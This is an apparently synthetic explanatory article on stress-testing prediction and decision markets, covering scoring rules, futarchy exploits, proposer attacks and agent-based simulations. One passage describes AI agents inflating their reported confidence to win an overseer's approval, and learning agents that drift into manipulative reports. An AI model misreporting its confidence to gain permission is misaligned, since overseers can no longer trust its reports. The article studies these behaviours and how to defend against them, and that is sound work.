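# Testing forecast-based decision mechanisms with simulated and adversarial agents before deployment

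## How forecast-based decisions work and what incentives they can hide

A forecast-based mechanism is a rule that turns participants' predictions into a decision and pays the participants according to those predictions. A company choosing between two suppliers could ask its staff how likely each is to deliver on time, sign with the one that gets the higher forecast, and pay the staff some months later according to how accurate they were. Proposed uses range from making a single hiring choice to governing whole organisations. These mechanisms are appealing because people with useful knowledge are scattered and often have no reason to speak up, and paying them for accuracy gives them one.

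A prediction can both earn its author money and influence the decision, and sometimes a participant can earn more by influencing the decision than by predicting well. A hidden incentive is a reward for behaviour that the designer did not intend and that the stated rules do not make obvious. An exploit is a concrete strategy that profits from a hidden incentive. Theorists have found some exploits by analysis, but others were discovered only after traders had made money from them. Testing before deployment means looking for exploits before they can do much harm, by running the mechanism with simulated participants or by having people and programs attack it.

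### Paying for accuracy

The simplest mechanism pays a single forecaster. She reports a probability for each possible outcome, everyone waits to see what happens, and a formula, the scoring rule, fixes her pay. A proper scoring rule is one under which she expects to earn most by reporting what she believes. Chen and Pennock (2010), in *Designing Markets for Prediction*, a survey of the field, give the logarithmic scoring rule as a widely used example. If outcome i occurs, a forecaster who gave it probability rᵢ receives

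sᵢ(r) = aᵢ + b·ln(rᵢ)

where aᵢ is a constant and b, a positive number, sets the size of the stakes. Take a = 0 and b = 1, and a forecaster who believes that a project has a 0.2 chance of success. If she reports 0.2, her expected score is 0.2·ln 0.2 + 0.8·ln 0.8, about −0.500. Reporting 0.1 instead gives −0.545, and reporting 0.4 gives −0.592. (The scores are negative because logarithms of probabilities are; the constant can lift them above zero.)

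*Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) develops the market scoring rule, which extends scoring from one forecaster to many. There is always a current forecast, and anyone may replace it. Whoever replaces it receives the score of the new report minus the score of the old one. Under the logarithmic rule, this is b·ln(new/old), where "new" and "old" are the probabilities the two reports gave to the outcome that occurred. A participant therefore earns money for improving the forecast and loses money for making it worse. The intermediate scores cancel, so the sponsor pays only the score of the last report minus the score of the first. With m outcomes that start out equally likely, the sponsor never pays more than b·ln m, however many people take part.

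Most people would rather buy and sell than type in probabilities, and the same payments can take the form of a market. An automated market maker is a program that always quotes a price. It sells one contract for each outcome, and a contract pays $1 if its outcome occurs. Brown and McCormick (2026), in *Carroll Mechanisms*, set out the bookkeeping. If qᵢ is the number of contracts sold on outcome i, the program tracks a cost function

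C(q) = b·ln Σ exp(qᵢ/b)

and charges each trader the amount by which her trade raises it. The price of contract i at any moment is exp(qᵢ/b) divided by the sum of the same term over all outcomes. Prices add up to 1, and traders read them as probabilities.

With b = 100 and two outcomes at 0.5 each, a trader who wants to push "yes" to 0.6 must buy about 40.5 contracts for $22.31. If the answer is yes, she makes $18.23, and if it is no, she loses her $22.31. These amounts equal the logarithmic scoring rule's payments, which are 100·ln(0.6/0.5) for yes and 100·ln(0.4/0.5) for no.

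When b is small, a few contracts can swing the price, and when it is large, even heavy trading barely moves it. The sponsor's possible loss grows in proportion to b. Chen and Pennock call setting b "more art than science". They also point out that the honesty guarantee holds only for a participant who trades once. Someone who can trade again may bluff first to mislead the others, then profit by correcting their mistakes.

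### Letting the forecasts decide

In a decision market, participants forecast the outcome of each available action, and a decision rule maps the final forecasts to the action taken. Hanson's original design has one conditional market per action, and the operator voids the markets for actions that nobody took and refunds the bets. Futarchy applies this idea to governance. A proposal passes if conditional markets predict a better value of some agreed measure when it passes than when it fails. People still have to choose the measure and word the proposition, and *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) warns that a handful of parties may do both, even where the members voted to adopt the system.

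An example with two options shows what can go wrong. The current forecast of success is 0.7 for option A and 0.6 for option B. The decision-maker chooses the option with the higher final forecast and pays participants by the logarithmic market scoring rule with b = 1. Only the forecast for the chosen option is scored, because nobody learns how the other option would have turned out. The last participant to report agrees with the 0.7 for A but knows that B's true chance of success is 0.2.

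If she is honest, she leaves the forecast for A unchanged and lowers the forecast for B to 0.2. The decision-maker then takes A, so her improvement to the forecast for B is never scored. She earns 0 because she didn't change the forecast for A.

Now suppose she reports A at 0.1 and B at 0.2. B leads, the decision-maker takes B, and her correct forecast for B replaces a bad one. Her expected payment is

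0.2·ln(0.2/0.6) + 0.8·ln(0.8/0.4) ≈ 0.335

and the chance of success has fallen from 0.7 to 0.2. The absurd forecast for A costs her nothing, because the market for A is void. As *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* puts it, decision markets allow manipulation that is costless after the fact.

Two measures describe the damage. The deviation gain is how much more a participant earns from an exploit than from honest participation, given what the others do; here it is 0.335. The decision loss is how much worse the chosen action is than the one honest forecasts would have selected; here it is 0.5. The two measures need not rise and fall together. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues) describes a manager choosing between two developers whom the market gives a 60% and an 80% chance of finishing on time. An expert who thinks the true figures are 70% and 80%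 can earn something only if the manager hires the first developer, so she lowers the market's forecast for the second. Under the logarithmic rule with b = 1, she gains only about 0.02, while by her estimates the manager's chance of an on-time finish falls by ten percentage points. In both cases, the participant wants the decision-maker to choose the option on which the current forecast is most wrong, regardless of how good that option is.

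The exploit depends on the attacker moving last. If a colleague who believed in A could still reply, he would raise the forecast for A back to 0.7 and expect to earn 0.7·ln(0.7/0.1) + 0.3·ln(0.3/0.9), about 1.03. The decision-maker would then choose A, and the attacker would expect to lose the same amount. A simulation in which the attacker always moves early could easily miss the exploit.

Othman and Sandholm gave the first formal treatment of this problem in 2010. They found that a decision-maker who simply takes the action that looks best can at least get a single expert to identify the best action honestly. They also proved that when several experts report in turn, no scoring rule makes an honest prediction each expert's best report under that decision rule.

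### The randomized repair and its price

Chen and colleagues solved this problem. The decision-maker gives every action a nonzero probability, draws one at random, and divides each payment by the probability of the action drawn. This scales up the payments for rarely drawn actions by exactly enough to offset their rarity. An expert's expected payment is then the sum of what she would expect to earn in separate prediction markets, one for each action, and it doesn't depend on the final odds between the actions.

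In the running example, suppose the decision-maker takes the leading option with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. An honest participant now has a one in ten chance that B is tried. Her expected 0.335 on B is divided by 0.1 and then weighted by 0.1, so it remains 0.335. A liar also expects 0.335 from B, but A is tried one time in ten, and her false forecast for it brings an expected loss of 1.033. Her expected total is therefore −0.698.

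| Report on A and B | Expected payment, leader always taken | Chance of success | Expected payment, 0.9/0.1 draw | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest (0.7, 0.2) | 0 | 0.70 | 0.335 | 0.65 |
| Exploit (0.1, 0.2) | 0.335 | 0.20 | −0.698 | 0.25 |

Chen and colleagues also proved that a market can strictly reward honesty only if its decision rule gives every action some chance of being taken. If an action has no chance, two experts who disagree only about that action expect the same pay from any given report. No payment formula can then make a different report strictly best for each of them.

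In the table, giving B a 0.1 chance lowers the probability of success under honest reports from 0.70 to 0.65. It also makes payments more variable. If B is chosen and fails, the honest participant collects 6.93 instead of 0.693, and if B is chosen and succeeds, she loses 10.99. The theorem assumes that she cares only about her average payment. Cutting B's chance to 0.01 raises the probability of success to 0.695 but multiplies payments on B by a hundred instead of ten, and as the smallest probability approaches zero, the decision-maker's worst-case loss grows without limit. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest setting each action's minimum probability by dividing the largest payment it could trigger, before scaling, by the available budget. For B, that payment is 0.693, so a budget of 6.93 gives a minimum probability of 0.1.

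The manager may also be tempted to break her promise when the draw selects the slower developer, and Chen and colleagues concede that keeping it "is simply not credible behavior". If participants expect her to override the draw, they again gain nothing by giving honest information about B, and the old exploit returns.

The proof covers only participants with no stake of their own in the decision. Suppose the participant in the example privately gains x whenever the decision-maker takes B. Under the randomized rule, the original lie of reporting 0.1 and 0.2 becomes worthwhile only when x reaches about 1.29. But she could instead report both options near 0.45, with B slightly above A. This makes B the leader and reduces her forecasting payments by only 0.265 in total, so lying becomes worthwhile when x reaches about 0.33. Anyone who tested the randomized rule against the original lie alone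 would overestimate its safety margin nearly fourfold.

Other fixes do not require choosing actions at random. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) has forecasters compete in a zero-sum game, where each earns only what the others lose. With two forecasters, a decision-maker can average their predictions, always take the action that looks best, and still reward honesty about that action. This seems to work only if the rival forecaster is well informed.

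If another participant still reports 0.7 for A and 0.6 for B, the participant in the running example can report 0.05 for A and 0.2 for B, which makes the averages 0.375 and 0.4. The decision-maker then chooses B, and she earns the same 0.335 as before. A more modest approach is to ask experts for less information. According to *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026), Oesterheld and Conitzer proved in 2020 that when reports drive the decision, an expert will truthfully reveal only the expected value of the action she recommends. A decision-maker who doesn't need honest forecasts for the rejected options loses little from this limit.

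### Selection, influence and settlement

Hidden incentives can also arise when nobody lies. For example, suppose a bent coin is equally likely to have a 0.2 or a 0.6 chance of heads, and a contract pays $1 on heads. A buyer should pay up to $0.40. But if a machine will scan the coin after the sale, and the buyer will get her money back unless the chance of heads is at least 0.5, she should pay up to $0.60. That is 50% more for the same coin, because her bet now stands only if the chance of heads is 0.6.

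Suppose a decision market is used to choose which of two coins to toss, and each contract pays out if its coin lands heads. Coin A has a 0.60 chance of heads. Coin B has a 0.59 chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 0.41 chance of being one that always lands tails. The operator will toss the coin whose contract has the higher price and void the other market. A trader who expects others to find out the truth about B before the market closes will pay more for B than for A. If B is the tails coin, its price will collapse, the operator will void its market, and she will get a refund. If B is the heads coin, she will win for certain. B can therefore trade above A even though A is the better bet on present knowledge.

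How much harm this does is disputed. If the truth about B comes out in time, the operator ends up with the right coin. As B starts to look like the coin the operator will toss, the refund becomes less likely and holders of B have a reason to sell. The final ranking may therefore deserve more trust than the prices of options that are far from winning. The problem is worse in markets that only advise, because the person deciding may know things that traders do not. If a board sacks its chief executive only when the private accounts look bad, the share price conditional on a sacking will be low even if the sacking would help. That price is low because a sacking would reveal bad accounts, and anyone who reads it as the effect of the sacking will choose badly.

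Randomization helps here too. Suppose the owner tosses the coin with probability 0.9 after a good scan and 0.1 after a bad one, and divides all gains and losses by that probability. The division offsets the difference in how often each kind of coin is tossed, so the fair price is $0.40 again.

Some participants in a prediction market can influence the outcome they are betting on. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) gives the example of a congressional staffer who knows more than the public about a coming vote and can also affect it. In the paper's model, Alice trades with a market maker whose price starts at 0.5, Bob may trade after her, and then both vote. The contract pays the average of the two votes, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. Once Alice has pushed the price above 0.5, her best vote is yes, whatever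 she privately knows. If Bob is likely enough to trade and she expects him to lean towards yes, then under the logarithmic market scoring rule she sets the price at exactly 0.8. Bob then pushes it to 1 and both vote yes. With the liquidity parameter b set to 1, they make a total profit of 0.693, with 0.470 going to Alice and 0.223 to Bob. Alice stops at 0.8 because at any higher price Bob would do better to vote no and move the price back to 0.5.

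The final price in this example is a perfect forecast, so it would pass an accuracy check, but it reflects almost none of what Alice and Bob knew. Alice's price is an honest estimate only when Bob is likely to stay out of the market and vote sincerely. In one case that Chakraborty and Das work out, with a quadratic scoring rule, he has to stay out more than 95% of the time.

Other traders cannot change the event but can change how it is recorded at settlement, when the operator reads off a price, a count or an official figure and pays accordingly. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) studies a contract on the platform Polymarket that paid $1 if Bitcoin stood higher at the end of a five-minute window than at its start. After the contract launched, net order flow on Binance, a large cryptocurrency exchange, jumped by about 50% in the final ten seconds before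 each close. Part of the price movement reversed within another ten seconds, whereas news would have moved the price permanently. The pattern largely disappeared once Polymarket began to settle on a 60-second average, which cuts the effect of a ten-second push to a sixth. A futarchy that uses a market price as its agreed measure is vulnerable to the same kind of manipulation.

### AI systems as forecasters, traders and users

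An AI system can be the forecaster. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, analyse an agent that reports how confident it is that an action will succeed. A proper scoring rule rewards the agent for accuracy, and the same report determines whether it gets permission to act. If permission is worth γ to the agent and accuracy has weight β, the agent compares γ with β times the expected score it loses by misreporting.

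Under a quadratic score, which penalises the squared distance between report and outcome, an agent that believes p but reports r raises its expected penalty by (p − r)². Suppose the overseer wants to approve only actions with at least a 0.7 chance of success, and permission is worth γ/β = 0.04 to the agent. If the overseer approves every report of 0.7 or more, agents with beliefs as low as 0.5 will claim 0.7, since (0.2)² = 0.04. Lovén and Tarkoma show that the overseer can correct for this exaggeration by raising the threshold, in this case to 0.9. All agents with beliefs of at least 0.7, and no others, will then find it worthwhile to report enough to be approved. This result holds however beliefs are distributed, but it depends on γ/β. If permission is really worth 0.09, agents with beliefs as low as 0.6 will also be approved.

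The exploit in the two-option example needed an option that nobody would score. In *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, AI agents receive a score on every task but still have a reason to misreport, because they also receive a reward for being allowed to do the task. Rewarding forecasts of rejected options more carefully does not remove that reason.

AI systems can also trade in decision markets, and a program can act on their forecasts. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022) simulates both. Its example is an advertising system that needs information from several companies, none of which wants to hand over its user data. Software agents report probabilities one after another, and an automated principal, which does not learn, acts on the last report. Each agent gradually adjusts its reporting to raise its own score. The agents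 learned to report accurately under the randomized rule, but manipulative behaviour emerged under the deterministic rule, although nobody had programmed any agent to manipulate.

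## Defining what the test must rule out

A test can refute the claim that a mechanism is safe only if the claim specifies who might attack, what they could do and how much harm would be too much. Otherwise, its defender can dismiss any awkward result as unrealistic. A testable claim lists the attackers, their possible moves and their budgets, and sets limits on how much they can gain and how much they can worsen the decision. A single exploit that meets those conditions and exceeds either limit refutes the claim.

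A simulation without traders can't show whether traders could exploit the mechanism. Weidener and Shilina (2025), in *Futarchy in decentralized science*, compared past decisions of VitaDAO, an online organisation that funds research, with those futarchy would have favoured, and found full agreement. But they ran no markets, and they themselves estimated the value of each proposal passing or failing, already knowing how the votes had gone. They acknowledge that the exercise doesn't validate market-based decisions.

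### Gain, loss and cost

Let h be honest participation and s any other strategy in the action space, the set of moves the test allows. Let π be a participant's total expected payoff, given what the others do, and m the part of it that the mechanism pays. V is the expected value of the resulting decision. The measures are

deviation gain = max over s of [π(s) − π(h)]

decision loss from s = V(h) − V(s)

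cost of attack = min over s that achieve the attacker's aim of [m(h) − m(s) + e]

where e is spending outside the mechanism, such as submission fees and bribes. If an attacker privately gains x from an action and raises its probability by Δq, she comes out ahead when x·Δq exceeds the cost of attack.

In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) defines a single expert's gain from reporting r while believing p as S(r, p) − S(p, p), where S includes both her pay for accuracy and her benefit from the decision. In his example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park, or in a banquet hall if rain is likely, and the weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner. Boutilier proves that if the mayor knows the forecaster's private benefits to within δ and adjusts the forecaster's pay to cancel them, the forecaster can gain at most 2δ by lying. He considers it more important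 to bound the harm to the mayor. The previous section's example of a manager choosing between two developers shows why, since the expert's gain was tiny but the manager's loss was serious.

A trader's deviation gain can also be positive when the decision loss is zero. *Strategy-Proof Prediction Markets* (Ghoneim and Williamson, 2012) lists delayed reporting, along with false reports, as a way to manipulate a market. A trader who withholds her information until just before the close may earn more than if she had reported it early, but the decision-maker still gets it in time.

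Other attackers are willing to lose money in the market. Huang and Shoham (2014), in *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, imagine a market on how often other researchers will cite a paper. The paper's author, an assistant professor awaiting a tenure decision, would pay more than $1 for a contract that returns at most $1 in order to push the price up. A test that checked only for trading profits would not detect this manipulation.

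The cost of attack must be defined as the minimum over all successful attacks, because the obvious attack is often not the cheapest. Suppose the two-option market from the previous section has the right forecasts, 0.7 for A and 0.2 for B, and the decision-maker always chooses the option with the higher forecast. A supporter of B could raise B's forecast to 0.71, at an expected cost of 0.558 with b = 1. She could instead lower A's forecast to 0.19, which costs nothing because the decision-maker then chooses B and the operator voids the market for A. Either attack lowers the chance of success by 0.5, from 0.7 to 0.2.

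Few useful mechanisms will eliminate every gain from deviating, so a specification needs to set a tolerance for such gains. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) studies markets on questions whose answers nobody can check, where traders' pay depends on a reference participant's report instead of the outcome. The paper derives an upper bound on the gain from lying and calculates how much information the reference participant needs to keep that gain below a chosen tolerance, ε. Brown and McCormick conclude that such markets are truthful only if participants share the same beliefs before they receive private information. A specification therefore also has to state what participants believe at the start.

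### Listing attackers and their moves

To build the list, a tester can follow one decision from the drafting of the proposal to the recording of the result and write down everyone who can affect it. For each person, the tester records what they know, what they gain from each possible action, how much money they can put up and when they can move. The tester then lists the moves each person could make, including those the rules don't cover.

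| Attacker | Aim | Moves in the market | Moves outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed trader | Trading profit | False reports, delay, trading last | Withholding or leaking information |
| Proposer | Approval and payment | Buying in support of the proposal | Vague wording, timed disclosures, non-delivery, threats |
| Holder of an outside stake | A particular decision | Trading at a loss | Lobbying, paying others to trade |
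| Colluding group | A shared profit or decision | Coordinated trades, cornering supply | Side payments |
| Owner of many false accounts | Escaping limits on one person | Extra turns, posing as a rival | Flooding the agenda with proposals |
| Settler | Profit from the recorded result | Trading before ruling | Recording a false outcome |

The order in which participants trade also matters. *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (2024) defines an "efficient markets assumption" under which the last participant knows the true expected effect of every option. Testers can test how much a mechanism depends on that assumption by letting the attacker trade after the best-informed participant.

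The effect of an attack also depends on what the other traders know about the attacker. *Market manipulation with outside incentives* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2014) considers a vaccine maker that profits if a flu market leads the government to order more doses. When everyone knows about this stake, there are often equilibria in which the company's trades still reveal everything it knows, because it makes a costly trade to earn the others' trust. When the others are uncertain about the stake and it is large enough, no such equilibrium exists. In Huang and Shoham's model, the honest trader ignores a manipulator he has identified. A manipulator he doesn't suspect pretends to have the strongest possible evidence, while one he partly suspects varies the evidence she pretends to have.

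Hanson accepts that a single trader or a coordinated cabal could steer a decision towards the option they know most about. But he writes in *Futarchy Details*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that he finds it hard to take the problem seriously when many traders compete. Testers can check this by running the same attack against many rivals, then few, then none. Competition is not always present in real markets. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (2023) reports that Rasooly and Rozzi found manipulated prices could persist for 60 days, especially in markets with few traders and low volume.

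False accounts do no harm under some rules but defeat others. Under a plain market scoring rule, splitting one trade among ten accounts leaves the total payment unchanged, because the intermediate scores cancel. Huang and Shoham propose limiting how far a trader can move the price in one round, but a trader with ten accounts can move it up to ten times as far if each account gets its own turn. The problem is worse in a zero-sum contest between two forecasters. If one person owns both accounts, her winnings and losses cancel whatever she reports, so she can steer the decision without a net loss.

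### Five attacks by a proposer

Moves outside the market are the hardest to list. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a 2026 post on the Ethereum Research forum by the pseudonymous writer distbit, describes several. It concerns asset futarchy, in which the agreed measure is the price of the organisation's own token. Traders can buy PASS tokens, which become ordinary tokens if the proposal passes, or FAIL tokens, which become ordinary tokens if it fails. The operator cancels trades made under the outcome that doesn't happen. In distbit's examples, a proposal passes if PASS trades at least 2% above FAIL.

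In the attack that distbit calls bag-holder extraction, a proposer asks for $1m for consulting work that the organisation doesn't need. Sceptics think a token will be worth $0.98 if the proposal passes and $1.00 if it fails. The proposer places a buy wall, a standing order to buy every PASS token on offer at $1.02, and so overpays by $0.04 per token. She breaks even if the sceptics sell 25m tokens ($1m/$0.04). If they sell only 10m, she overpays by $400,000 in total and keeps $600,000 of the $1m. If the proposal fails, she loses no more than the cost of submitting it.

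If the $1m payment were the only harm, a drop of two cents per token would imply 50m tokens in all, so opponents would have to sell half of them to stop her. Many holders won't sell at $1.02, because selling a PASS token means giving up a share in the organisation if the proposal passes, and they may prefer a share in a slightly poorer organisation to cash. Letting outsiders sell PASS tokens short brings in more opposition, though short sellers risk heavy losses if the proposal turns out to be good. In *No-Corner Futarchy*, another Overcoming Bias post, Hanson similarly worries that a coalition holding most of the tokens could dominate selling in one branch. He recommends trading capped, bet-like contracts that anyone can create from cash.

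Resistance-contingent delivery starts with a good proposal. The organisation would pay $300,000 for a partnership that costs the proposer $180,000 to deliver. The proposer again buys PASS tokens at $1.02. If she doesn't deliver, each is worth $0.99 and she loses $0.03. If opponents sell her 4m tokens, she loses $120,000 by not delivering, which is less than the work would cost, so she takes the payment and delivers nothing. If they sell her 10m, not delivering would cost her $300,000, so she does the work, which makes the tokens worth what she paid.

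Her deviation gain is therefore $180,000 − $0.03·n when that is positive, and zero otherwise. With 4m tokens it is $60,000, and at 6m it is zero. Di, Dimitrov and He (2019), in *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets*, point out that earlier models treated working hard on a project as no more of a burden to the trader than not doing so. A simulation built on that assumption would leave out the proposer's reason for not delivering. The test budget has to include capital as well as losses, because to lose $120,000 on 4m tokens, the proposer needs $4.08m to buy them.

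Proposal convexity maximisation depends on when information is disclosed. For example, a $600,000 advertising campaign might be worth $1.2m if a major exchange joins, which has a 20% chance of happening, and $100,000 otherwise. On average it loses $280,000. But if the exchange's decision becomes public during trading, the campaign will tend to pass only when the exchange has joined, so PASS tokens trade as though the exchange will probably join. The same effect lifted the price of coin B in the previous section, and Hanson calls it decision selection bias in the Overcoming Bias post *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*. A proposer can create the bias deliberately by leaving an important detail unsettled. distbit admits that the simple calculation overstates the effect, because some bad versions will pass too.

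Vague wording can deter opponents from trading, an attack distbit calls counter-manipulation deterrence. For example, a proposer asks for $750,000 for a trading package, keeps the terms confidential and buys PASS tokens at $1.02. A sceptic who sells 1m tokens makes $26,000 if the package is bad but loses $60,000 if the hidden terms are good. If he thinks there is a 40% chance that the terms are good, he expects to lose $8,400 and stays out, even though he thinks the proposal is probably bad. He would sell only if he put the chance of good terms below about 30%.

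An attacker can carry out fail-branch sabotage without trading. Suppose a company that supplies liquidity asks for a $500,000 grant that is worth only $100,000 to the organisation, and threatens to withdraw its services if refused. The grant brings the PASS price to $0.99, but the threat lowers the FAIL price from $1.00 to $0.965, so PASS clears the hurdle. All the forecasts are honest, and given the threat, paying is the better choice. The decision loss is therefore zero when measured against honest forecasts made after the threat. The tester has to set the benchmark before any attacker acts. Here that benchmark is the original FAIL price of $1.00, which gives a loss of one cent per token.

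distbit proposes enforceable delivery contracts, short selling, some random decisions and human reviewers who reject vague or threatening proposals. But the reviewers could approve their own malicious proposals and block everyone else's, so they belong on the list of attackers too. distbit knows of no other defence that covers all five attacks.

All these figures are hypothetical, and they don't come from one consistent market, because $600,000 of value moves the token price by 2% in the advertising example and by 0.6% in the confidential-package example. The attacks are less serious if opponents would sell many tokens, but the post gives no data on how many they would sell.

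The main objection in the thread is that holders would sell far more than distbit assumes. If someone can extract 2% of an organisation's value today, others will probably do it tomorrow, so holders should discount PASS tokens by much more than 2%. The commenter gave an example from his own experience, a proposal to Kleros, another blockchain organisation, to hire someone at an inflated price. The direct cost might have been 1 or 2%, but he would have discounted the token by 5 to 10% if the proposal had passed.

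distbit replied that each proposal faces the same hurdle, so one bad approval need not cause another. It may only reveal that the organisation was already easy to rob. The commenter answered that this is still a reason to sell, since a holder who sees the proposal pass learns that he owns part of a vulnerable organisation. distbit agreed that this could protect against the attack, but only if the vulnerability lasts, and only if the designer leaves in place the selection bias that other proposers can exploit. Many holders might still keep their tokens even at the larger discount.

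The objection changes the size of the problem more than its nature. If passing the proposal lowers a token's value by 5%, the buy wall costs $0.07 per token and breaks even at about 14.3m tokens instead of 25m. At 10%, it breaks even at about 8.3m. A trial could measure whether opponents would sell that many. Hanson considers the same defence in *Futarchy Details*, but he isn't confident that speculators would block proposals that merely redistribute ownership, which he calls the hardest issue he knows of.

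### A specification for the two-option example

Suppose options A and B are suppliers, success means on-time delivery, and the buyer uses the randomized rule. The true chances of success are 0.7 for A and 0.2 for B.

| Item | Setting |
|---|---|
| Mechanism | Logarithmic market scoring rule, b = $1,000; the leader wins with probability 0.9; payments divided by the probability of the supplier drawn |
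| Forecasts before the attack | 0.7 for A, 0.6 for B |
| Honest benchmark | The last trader lowers B to 0.2; the chance of success is 0.65 |
| Attackers | An informed trader with no stake; an agent who earns $500 if B wins; two such agents together; any of these with ten accounts |
| Budget | A deposit covering an honest trader's largest possible loss, $10,986 |
| Moves | Any reports at any time, including last; keeping news about B private until the close |
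| Tolerated gain | $50 |
| Tolerated decision loss | 0.02 in the chance of success, from any attack that pays |
| Outside the test | Threats, non-delivery, false delivery records |

A calculation refutes this version of the claim. The informed trader gains nothing by lying, but one of B's agents can profit from the cheaper lie in the previous section, reporting both suppliers near 0.45. This lie costs her $265 at these stakes and raises B's chance of winning by 0.8, which is worth $400 to her. She gains $135, and the chance of success falls from 0.65 to 0.25.

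Doubling b to $2,000 raises the cost of the attack to $530, which deters a lone agent. Two agents together stand to earn $800, so they still gain $270. At b = $3,000 their gain is only $5, well within the tolerance, but the attack is still profitable and the decision loss is still 0.40. The attack stops being profitable when b reaches about $3,020, at which point an honest trader needs a deposit of about $33,000.

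## Building the simulated market and its participants

Arithmetic was enough to refute the supplier specification because the attacker traded last and nobody could respond. When several people trade in turn, each with private information, the tester usually has to write the market as a program and run it many times. In such a program, called an agent-based model, many programmed participants act by their own rules, and their interaction produces the market outcome. Each choice the tester makes in building the model can hide an exploit.

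### The world, the signals and the payments

The tester first sets the true chances of success, say 0.7 for supplier A and 0.2 for supplier B, and can therefore calculate the decision loss exactly. In a real decision, people can only estimate this loss because nobody learns how the rejected supplier would have performed.

Whether a test reveals an exploit depends on the starting forecasts as well as the true chances. The exploit in the two-option example was profitable because the market started with B at 0.6, and the test would have missed it if B had started at its true 0.2. Drawing many combinations of true chances and starting forecasts at random is safer. The program must also let participants affect outcomes wherever they could in reality. If it draws each delivery from a fixed probability, no simulated supplier can win the contract and then deliberately fail to deliver.

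Each participant then receives a private signal. In *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, Maresca (2026) gave each simulated trader the results of 200 random draws from the true probability. A trader who sees 12 successes and starts with no view either way should estimate (12 + 1)/(200 + 2), or about 0.064. The tester can see everyone's signals, so she can calculate the best estimate from the pooled signals and compare the market price with it.

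If the simulation gives every trader independent signals, it will probably overstate how well the other traders can correct a false forecast. Ten traders with 200 independent draws each have 2,000 draws in total, but ten colleagues who read the same trade magazine may know little more than one of them does.

The program should run the same payment and settlement code as the live mechanism, because a cleaner rewrite is likely to leave out the rounding, fees, refunds and tie-breaks where some exploits begin. For example, the cheap lie in the supplier specification puts B just above A, with both near 0.45, so its effect depends on how the code rounds forecasts and breaks ties. The tester can check the code against hand-calculated answers. With b = $1,000 and the randomized rule, a trader who lowers B from 0.6 to 0.2 should earn $335 on average, and splitting her trade among ten accounts shouldn't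 change the total.

The tester needs many runs to confirm the average gain of $335, because the trade pays nothing nine times out of ten and otherwise either earns $6,931 or loses $10,986. The standard deviation is about $2,480, so she needs about 9,400 runs to estimate the average to within $50, the maximum tolerated gain, with 95% confidence. She can avoid the noise by calculating each expected payment from the true chances instead of drawing outcomes, but then she won't see that a cautious trader might refuse a bet that can lose $10,986.

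The honest baseline is a run in which every participant reports what they believe. The tester records the payments and the decision, then replaces one participant with an attacker and reruns the market with the same signals and random draws, so that any initial difference between the runs comes from the attack. She also has to check that the baseline decision is good, because if the honest traders barely use their information, it may already be so poor that an attack can hardly make it worse.

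### A hundred traders and one whale

*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source model of an election betting market, built to find out how far one very rich trader, a "whale", could distort the price. In most runs, 100 ordinary traders bet over 100 rounds on a true value that drifts at random between 0 and 1. The traders differ in the following ways.

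| Attribute | What it does | Usual value |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Limits the size of orders | $100 to $1,000 |
| Expertise, e | Sets the noise in the trader's signal, which has variance 1 − e | About 0.9 |
| Stubbornness, s | Sets the weight on the trader's old estimate | About 0.3 |
| Bias | Shifts every signal by a fixed amount | 0 |
| Risk aversion | Makes orders smaller | 0 to 1 |

In every round each trader receives a new signal and updates her estimate:

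new estimate = (1 − s)·(signal − bias) + s·(old estimate)

With s = 0.3 and no bias, a trader who thought the value was 0.5 and sees a signal of 0.8 raises her estimate to 0.71. She then chooses the order that maximises her expected utility. In the simplest case, a trader with budget B, estimate V and no existing holdings orders B(V − m)/(m(1 − m)) contracts at price m. With $500 and an estimate of 0.6, she would order 200 contracts at a price of 0.5, for $100.

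The program matches buyers and sellers at random and then moves the price:

new price = old price + λ·(net demand/total order volume)

The constant λ limits how far the price can move in one round. If λ is 0.05 and traders place orders to buy 600 contracts and sell 400, net demand is a fifth of the volume, so the price rises by 0.01.

The whale has a fixed estimate of 0.6, which is 0.1 above the expected true value, and never learns. Smart and colleagues varied its share of the market's money and found that it needed about 40% to cause a meaningful error, which is about 67 times the average budget of the other traders. They also derived a formula for the price error once the market settles:

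price error = whale's share of capital × error in the whale's estimate

The formula gives an error of 0.04 for a whale with 40% of the money and 0.01 for one with 10%. In simulations where the whale had half the money and its bias varied, the errors agreed with the formula.

The 40% figure seems to be the point at which an error of 0.1 in the whale's estimate stands out from the market's ordinary noise. It is not a general safety margin, because the formula has no threshold. A whale with 10% of the money could move the price just as far, by 0.04, by trading as if the value were 0.9 when it is really 0.5. To change the outcome of a decision market, a whale must close the gap between the two options. Suppose the formula held for both suppliers, with correct forecasts of 0.7 for A and 0.2 for B. A whale who bets as if A were certain to fail and B certain to succeed would need a third of the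 capital in each market, since a third of 0.7 plus a third of 0.8 equals the gap of 0.5.

In the model, traders herd by partly copying the market price, giving weight h to the price and 1 − h to the estimate they would otherwise have made. With a 30% whale, low and moderate herding made little difference to how quickly the price recovered. When everyone copied the price completely, it recovered more slowly and oscillated. The paper's algebra shows that errors generally die out if the average of h + (1 − h)s, weighted by budget, is below 1. The average equals 1 if every trader either copies the price completely (h = 1) or never learns (s = 1), and then nothing corrects the price.

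Herding can also make the distortion larger. If nobody is stubborn and budgets stay constant, solving the same balance of supply and demand with herding included gives

price error = ρΔ/(1 − h(1 − ρ))

where ρ is the whale's share and Δ is the error in its estimate. A 30% whale then moves the price by 30% of Δ when nobody herds, by 46% when h = 0.5, and by all of Δ when h = 1.

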